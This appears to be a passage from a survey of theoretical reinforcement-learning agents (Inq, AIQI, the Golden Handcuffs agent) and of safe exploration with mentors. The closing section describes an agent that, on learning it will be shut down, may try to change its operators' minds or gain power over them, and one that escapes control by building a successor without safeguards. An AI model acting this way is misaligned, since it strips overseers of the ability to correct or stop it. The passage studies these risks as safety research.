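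Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that this works. Their agent is called the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. It considers expeditions of every length m, where an expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain from its starting point. If an expedition would have started k steps ago, with k less than m, the agent takes its next action with probability

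min( 1/(m²(m+1)), η · expected information gain of the expedition ),

where η is a constant. With the remaining probability it does what AIXI would do. The fixed limits ensure that the probabilities never sum to more than 1.

Inq makes a new random choice at every step, whereas BayesExp commits to finishing an expedition once it starts. Even halfway through an expedition, Inq's expected reward is therefore close to that of exploiting what it knows. But this also makes long expeditions extremely rare. The chance that Inq chooses to follow a given five-step expedition at all five steps is at most 1 in 150⁵, or about one in 76 billion.

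The proof has three main steps. The prior has finite entropy, so the probability of exploring goes to 0. This can happen only if the expected information gain of every expedition goes to 0 too, so the agent's forecasts become accurate for every plan of a given length, including plans it doesn't follow. Finally, the agent's effective horizon is bounded, so accurate forecasts over a fixed number of steps are enough for it to choose well. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the result fails if the horizon grows without limit.

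The next table applies Thompson sampling and Inq to the two-hypothesis bandit. It assumes that Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis every 459 steps, that η is 1, and that Inq measures information in bits. The figures for Inq count only one-step expeditions, so Inq tries arm B at least as soon as the table shows.

| Strength of the threat (ε) | Thompson: chance of drawing the harmless bandit | Average wait before trying B | Inq: chance of trying B at each step | Average wait before trying B |
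|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 4,590 steps | 37% | 3 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 459,000 steps | 1% | 100 steps |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 459 million steps | 0.002% | 53,000 steps |

Cohen and colleagues also compared approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in grid worlds, where the agent searches for a single dispenser that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They ran 50 simulations for each setting, and the agents planned six steps ahead. The three performed about equally well on a 10 by 10 grid, but on a 20 by 20 grid Inq did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling.

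The likely reason is that Thompson sampling often sampled a dispenser location too far away to reach within six steps, and then moved at random. The other two always had a reason to visit new tiles. The experiment shows that seeking information is an efficient way to search a map, but none of the agents had a dogmatic prior.

Inq is incomputable, and so is every other agent that meets the standard for all computable environments. If a program can compute a deterministic policy, another program can compute an environment that gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent follows that policy and 1 whenever it does anything else. Cohen and colleagues note that a small change extends the argument to policies that choose at random.

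### An agent without a model of the world

All the agents so far keep a weighted list of possible environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI ("Universal AI with Q-Induction"), an agent that keeps no such list. It uses a universal mixture to predict its own future reward after each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random.

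AIQI learns these predictions by inserting past returns into its history. A return is the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. The agent can't calculate a return until those steps are over, so it adds returns only at regular intervals of at least H steps and uses a separate predictor for each possible position within the interval.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically optimal up to a tolerance, which can be any positive number chosen in advance. This means the gap between AIQI's value and the optimal value eventually stays at or below that tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.1 with γₜ = 0.99^t, their theorem requires at most one random action in 10,000 steps, and returns computed over 917 steps and divided into at least 10,000 levels. The gap doesn't shrink to 0 because the random actions never stop.

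The main assumption, called a grain of truth, is that each predictor gives some weight to the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. This is harder than giving weight to the true environment, because the policy depends on the predictors, so they would have to include a correct description of their own effects. One known solution uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

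If the prior contains a grain of truth, it can weight the predictors in any way, so a bad prior can delay AIQI but can't hold it to a bad policy forever. The fixed rate of exploration matters for this result. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t would, on average, try the door only once in its life, while an agent that explores at a fixed rate tries it infinitely often. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* uses a similar case to explain why simple random exploration with a falling rate can fail.

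Random actions are a very slow way to find anything that takes many steps, though. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent that prefers "up" and has the settings above would need 29 random "downs" in a row. The chance of this on any one attempt is about 10^(−125).

By the self-optimising theorem, AIXI can act well if it takes over the history of a policy that explored thoroughly enough. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI may fail to act well in the same situation, because it learns the returns that the earlier policy earned after each action. The return after a good action may be low only because the earlier policy acted badly afterwards.

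### Trying everything

These agents have no reason to think B is safe when they first explore it. If B does lead to hell, they see the same percepts before their first pull of it as they would if it were safe, so the waiting times in the table become their survival times. Inq with ε = 0.1 would survive for about three steps.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that this problem extends far beyond bandits. If an environment satisfies one assumption, then for any event that a history can record, such as the agent's destruction, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it.

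The paper calls an agent incapacitated when it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had that ability. But an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it had no way left to destroy itself. The paper compares this to mental hospitals, which take into account that patients could harm themselves even with a pen.

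The assumption, called No Heaven, is that in the true environment the value of the agent's policy doesn't come arbitrarily close to 1 as time goes on. Rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often, as long as they don't fill almost the whole effective horizon.

The proof first shows that the agent must try every computable plan of m steps in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

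1. Suppose the agent carries out the plan in this situation only n times in its whole life.
2. Consider an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until someone has carried out the plan n + 1 times, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is as computable as the true one.
3. The agent never completes the plan again, so it sees the same percepts in both environments. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1.
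4. Whenever the agent is one action away from completing the plan, the best possible value in the second environment is 1. If this happens infinitely often, the gap doesn't go to 0, and the agent isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.
5. For a one-step plan, every recurrence of the situation is such a moment. For longer plans, the paper argues one step at a time. If the agent carries out the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, it must also carry out the last one infinitely often.

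Now suppose that some plan, in some recurring situation, has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. The agent keeps trying it. Its chance of surviving 500 independent attempts is less than 1 per cent, and over an endless life it is 0. This is the reverse of what happens under the dogmatic prior, because the agent tries the plan in the hope of an imaginary heaven instead of avoiding it for fear of an imaginary hell.

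A slightly weaker version of the theorem applies to weakly asymptotically optimal agents. It covers only opportunities that take up a lasting share of the agent's time. According to the paper, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without the No Heaven assumption. AIQI does too, because its random actions give every finite plan a fixed minimum chance of being tried in every situation.

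The theorem doesn't establish how soon the agent will be destroyed. It also doesn't apply if the danger lasts only a limited time, or if the chance of destruction at each opportunity shrinks towards 0, but an agent has no general way of knowing that it lives in such an environment. In the paper, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump.

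### Traps and regret

An agent that ends up in hell can still be asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality depends on the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the value of the best policy from the current history onward. In hell, every policy has value 0, so the gap is 0. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that kills itself on the first step and receives 0 reward forever is even strongly asymptotically optimal in that environment.

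Regret is a stricter measure because it includes reward lost since the first step. The regret after m steps is the highest expected total reward of any policy over those steps, minus the agent's expected total. If regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than m, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible average.

No agent can guarantee this in all computable environments. In one of the two environments described earlier, going left on the first move leads to heaven and going right leads to hell, and in the other the directions are swapped. An agent that goes left has no regret in the first but loses a full point at every step in the second. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret after m steps is m/2 in both.

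Leike and colleagues therefore restrict the claim to recoverable environments. An environment is recoverable if following the worst possible policy until step t, instead of the optimal one, changes the best value an agent can expect from then on by an amount that goes to 0 as t grows. They prove that any agent that is optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret in such an environment, as long as its discounts are positive and decreasing and its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

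Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on the discounting. Suppose that recovering from any mistake takes 10 steps without reward, in an environment that otherwise gives a reward of 1 per step. With γₜ = 0.99^t, the agent always loses 9.6 per cent of the remaining value, however old it is, so the environment isn't recoverable. With the discount e^(−√t)/√t, which Leike and colleagues suggest, it loses about 5 per cent at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step one million. The horizon grows quickly enough for this loss to shrink toward zero, but still more slowly than the agent's age.

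Low regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality. The agent that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 20 after a million steps, although its gap never settles at 0. Low regret is arguably the more useful guarantee for an agent that can recover from its mistakes. But an agent can't recover from hell, so the regret theorem gives no guarantee in the environments where exploration can destroy the agent.

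## Fear of punishment as a safeguard, and guided exploration

An agent that explores alone can't find out that an action is deadly without taking it. Someone who already knows the environment could instead choose which actions the agent tries.

### A learning phase or a better prior

Squark, a participant on the forum LessWrong, proposed the forced training period in the 2015 discussion of Leike and Hutter's theorem. During this "pure learning" phase, the AI would rely on guarantees that don't depend on its prior, and only later start maximising expected reward. Squark held that there is no single correct prior, but expected every universal prior to lead to the same result if the phase lasted long enough. Squark granted that an absurd prior would require an extremely long phase.

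Wei Dai replied with the example of the prior that promises wonderful things for blowing up the sun, and asked how the operator would know when to stop training. If the prior favours this promise over ordinary physics by 1,000 to 1, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after a million harmless training steps.

Dai therefore wanted a better prior, perhaps one that is right for a particular person, that designers could somehow extract and build into the AI. Dai's essay *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* includes the view that a probability represents how much someone cares about a possible world. On this view, different people could have different right priors. Squark preferred this idea to that of a single correct prior.

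But Dai then questioned why an agent with the right prior would need a learning phase, since it would explore sensibly without being forced to. The phase would be useful only for a "semi-good" prior, which reliably becomes good after a certain amount of forced exploration, and Dai knew of no proposal for such a prior.

Squark replied that even an AI with a formula for the right prior couldn't work out all its consequences immediately. Its early decisions would depend on its uncertainty about mathematics as well as on the prior, so it would still need time to learn. Squark had earlier suggested a stage without external input for this learning. Dai was sceptical, since humans learn mathematics while observing the world, and thought a design that couldn't do both at once should be fixed. Squark wasn't sure of the idea either, but pointed out that an AI that can modify itself may damage itself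 irreversibly.

Squark's proposal works against false fears, because an operator can safely demonstrate a harmless action, but not against false hopes about dangerous actions, as Dai's example shows. An agent that feared everything new would have many false fears but few false hopes, and a teacher could correct the fears that mattered.

Later designs also rely on outside help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2019) announced a paper by Vanessa Kosoy on delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to avoid traps by sometimes letting an adviser choose an action.

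### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen designed the Golden Handcuffs agent, which fears novelty and learns from mentors, who may be human operators or trusted AI policies. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes environments with rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. If L = 999 and we rescale rewards so that the prior's range runs from 0 to 1, every actual reward is between 0.999 and 1. The agent therefore expects that a change could raise its reward by at most 0.001 but could also reduce it to 0.

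Most of the time the agent acts as AIXI would with this prior. This part of the agent is the optimiser. A mentor replaces it in two situations:

- If the best expected value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
- At random times, a mentor takes over for a longer session, so that the agent can learn from strategies it wouldn't have tried.

The random sessions become rarer and longer as the agent ages. In the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, a session starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. The table applies this schedule with γ = 0.99 and excludes the steps where a mentor acts because the expected value is low.

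| Age of the agent in steps | Chance of starting a session | Length of a session in steps | Share of time in sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 460 | 4% |

The share eventually goes to zero, but a human mentor would be busy for a very long time.

Low expected value, by contrast, calls in a mentor only a limited number of times. If the true environment μ has weight w(μ) and never gives a negative reward, the expected number of such steps over the agent's whole life is at most

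L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)).

For a 100-bit environment with L = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this is about 7 million steps. The limit exists because environments that predict a negative reward lose weight each time the reward turns out not to be negative. The agent may need longer than any computable function can bound to become confident that no reward will ever be negative. But it becomes confident about the near future much sooner, and discounting makes the near future count most.

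### Keeping up with the best mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. This comparison excludes mentors that the agent almost never selects. For any fixed margin, such as 0.01, the number of steps among the first T at which the agent's value is at least that far below the best mentor's grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3). If T is multiplied by 1,000, this limit is multiplied by about 100, so the share of bad steps it allows falls to about a tenth.

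Like asymptotic optimality, this comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so it doesn't count reward lost through earlier mistakes. A separate safety theorem deals with preventing such losses.

The result holds for any prior that gives the true environment positive weight, including a dogmatic prior extended to the wider range of rewards. If one mentor pulls arm B of the bandit, that mentor's sessions show that the threat is false, just as the technician's override did. A dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 may divide the weight of the true environment by 20, but the bound depends on this weight only through its logarithm. For a 100-bit environment, ln(1/w(μ)) rises from about 69 to 72. But if every mentor stays on arm A, the agent may stay there too.

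The constants in the bound are enormous. With one mentor, a 100-bit environment, L = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the limit on the total squared shortfall is larger than the number of steps, T, until T reaches about 2 × 10^25. No shortfall exceeds 1, so the total can never exceed T anyway, and the theorem guarantees nothing before then. The agent may still learn much faster than the bound implies.

### Leaving the first time to a mentor

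The safety theorem uses punishing environments much like those in the dogmatic prior. Let E be an event, such as the agent sending a launch command, that a program can recognise from the history up to and including the agent's latest action, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest such program. For every environment that fits the history so far, the prior also includes a twin that behaves identically until E first occurs and then gives a reward of −L forever.

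Suppose the twin's description is 20 bits longer than the original's. The agent then gives a probability of at least 2^(−20), about one in a million, to endless punishment after E. Experience before E doesn't reduce this probability, just as it leaves the dogmatic threat intact. Even if E would otherwise bring a reward of 1 forever, its expected value is at most

1 − (L + 1) · 2^(−20).

This is −1 or lower if L is at least about 2.1 million. The optimiser therefore never chooses an action that triggers E, because such an action would be worth −1 or less, and if every other action were as bad, a mentor would already be in control.

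In general, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the optimiser never triggers E before a mentor has done so. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event or the history. If the mentors never cause a catastrophe of this kind, neither does the agent.

The required L doubles with each additional bit of K(E), the complexity of the event. If K(E) rises by 10 bits, which is little more than one character of program text, L must be 2^10 = 1,024 times larger. In the example, it rises from 2.1 million to 2.1 billion. The limit on how often the agent calls in a mentor because of low expected value also becomes 1,024 times larger. The bound on the agent's performance contains terms with L² and L³, which grow by factors of about a million and a billion. Its main term is proportional to L² · T^(2/3), so the agent must be 1,024^6, or about 10^18, times older before the bound guarantees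 anything. For a catastrophe that takes a 100-byte program to recognise, L would have to exceed 10^240.

The reference machine also affects the result, because both K(E) and C depend on it. Suppose the prior favors Dai's hypothesis about the sun by 1,000 to 1 over the ordinary mixture. The punishing twins then have about a thousandth of their usual probability, and L must be about 1,000 times larger to outweigh the promised reward. A designer can compensate for a bad prior by increasing L, but only if they know roughly how bad the prior is.

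The protection weakens after mentors have triggered an event several times. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the optimiser can't be responsible for any of the first 36 occurrences, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it is responsible for the 37th. This allows the agent to take over useful actions that its mentors have demonstrated, but the optimiser may also repeat mistakes that a mentor has made repeatedly.

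The theorem also protects less well against events that only the next percept reveals. If an action looks routine but causes an explosion, the optimiser may take it. Once the explosion appears in the history, a large enough L ensures that a mentor takes over immediately, and the mentor can shut the agent down.

Some of the agent's caution is unrelated to danger. "The history is now exactly 2^20 bits long" is also a simple event that has never happened before, so the agent may call a mentor merely because its age has a short description. Such interruptions are limited, since the probabilities that measure novelty add up to less than 1 over the whole history.

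### A general fear in place of a rigged one

The Golden Handcuffs agent and the dogmatic agent both avoid untried actions for fear of a hell that their ordinary experience can't rule out. The dogmatic prior makes hell very probable, but the punishment is only a reward of 0. The Golden Handcuffs prior keeps the usual simplicity weights, which make hell very improbable, but the punishment is extremely large.

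Suppose the agent in the bandit knows that arm A is worth 0.3 and correctly expects 0.9 from arm B, apart from a one-in-a-million chance of hell. With L = 2.1 million, pulling B is worth about 0.9 − 2.1 = −1.2, so the agent stays with A. A dogmatic agent would also choose A, but its designer would have to select that arm in advance. This agent instead fears any simple event that hasn't happened yet, and its fear of B fades as mentors pull B without harm.

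The agent gives up the search for the best possible policy, a search that forces asymptotically optimal agents to try everything, however dangerous. It can outdo its mentors by choosing better among familiar actions, but it has no guarantee of finding a strategy that none of them would try. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it can't distinguish good novelty from bad. The theorem that blocks catastrophes also blocks any achievement that requires more skill than any mentor has. They suggest that more capable or adventurous mentors might help, if someone could formally verify that those mentors were safe.

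The same caution can protect against a badly specified reward. An agent might get high reward in an unforeseen way that harms the people it is meant to serve. If a simple program can recognise this strategy and no mentor would use it, a large enough L stops the optimiser from being the first to try it.

Michael Cohen and Hutter designed a forerunner of this agent in 2020. It also defers to a mentor, but it is pessimistic about which model of the world is true instead of allowing a wider range of rewards. It uses a method based on Thompson sampling to decide when to ask for help. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, its performance guarantee covers only one mentor and doesn't limit how long learning takes. They add that its safety guarantee weakens as the environment becomes more complex, while their own agent's doesn't.

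### Mentors, computation and successors

The mentors only need to know a safe action to take, whereas an overseer who vetoes bad choices has to recognise every dangerous action. But even this may be difficult when a mentor takes over in a situation it would never have entered. For example, a careful driver who gets the wheel at the edge of a cliff may have no safe move left. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event under these conditions.

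The agent is also incomputable. The 2020 work shows how to adjust the prior to guard against events that a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate the design, and say that experiments are needed to find out whether any setting of L is both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks.

Another difficulty is that the optimiser plans as if no mentor would ever take over. The researchers compare this to a machine that acts as if its off switch did nothing. Such a machine has no reason to protect the switch, but if it learns that its operators expect to shut it down and scrap it, it may try to change their minds or gain power over them. The researchers expect their agent to be more robust because it calls in the mentor when its own expectations are low, and the mentor can then redirect it or shut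 it down.

That remedy may fail if the agent has already built a successor without the handcuffs. The mentor would gain control of the original agent but might have no way to stop the successor.
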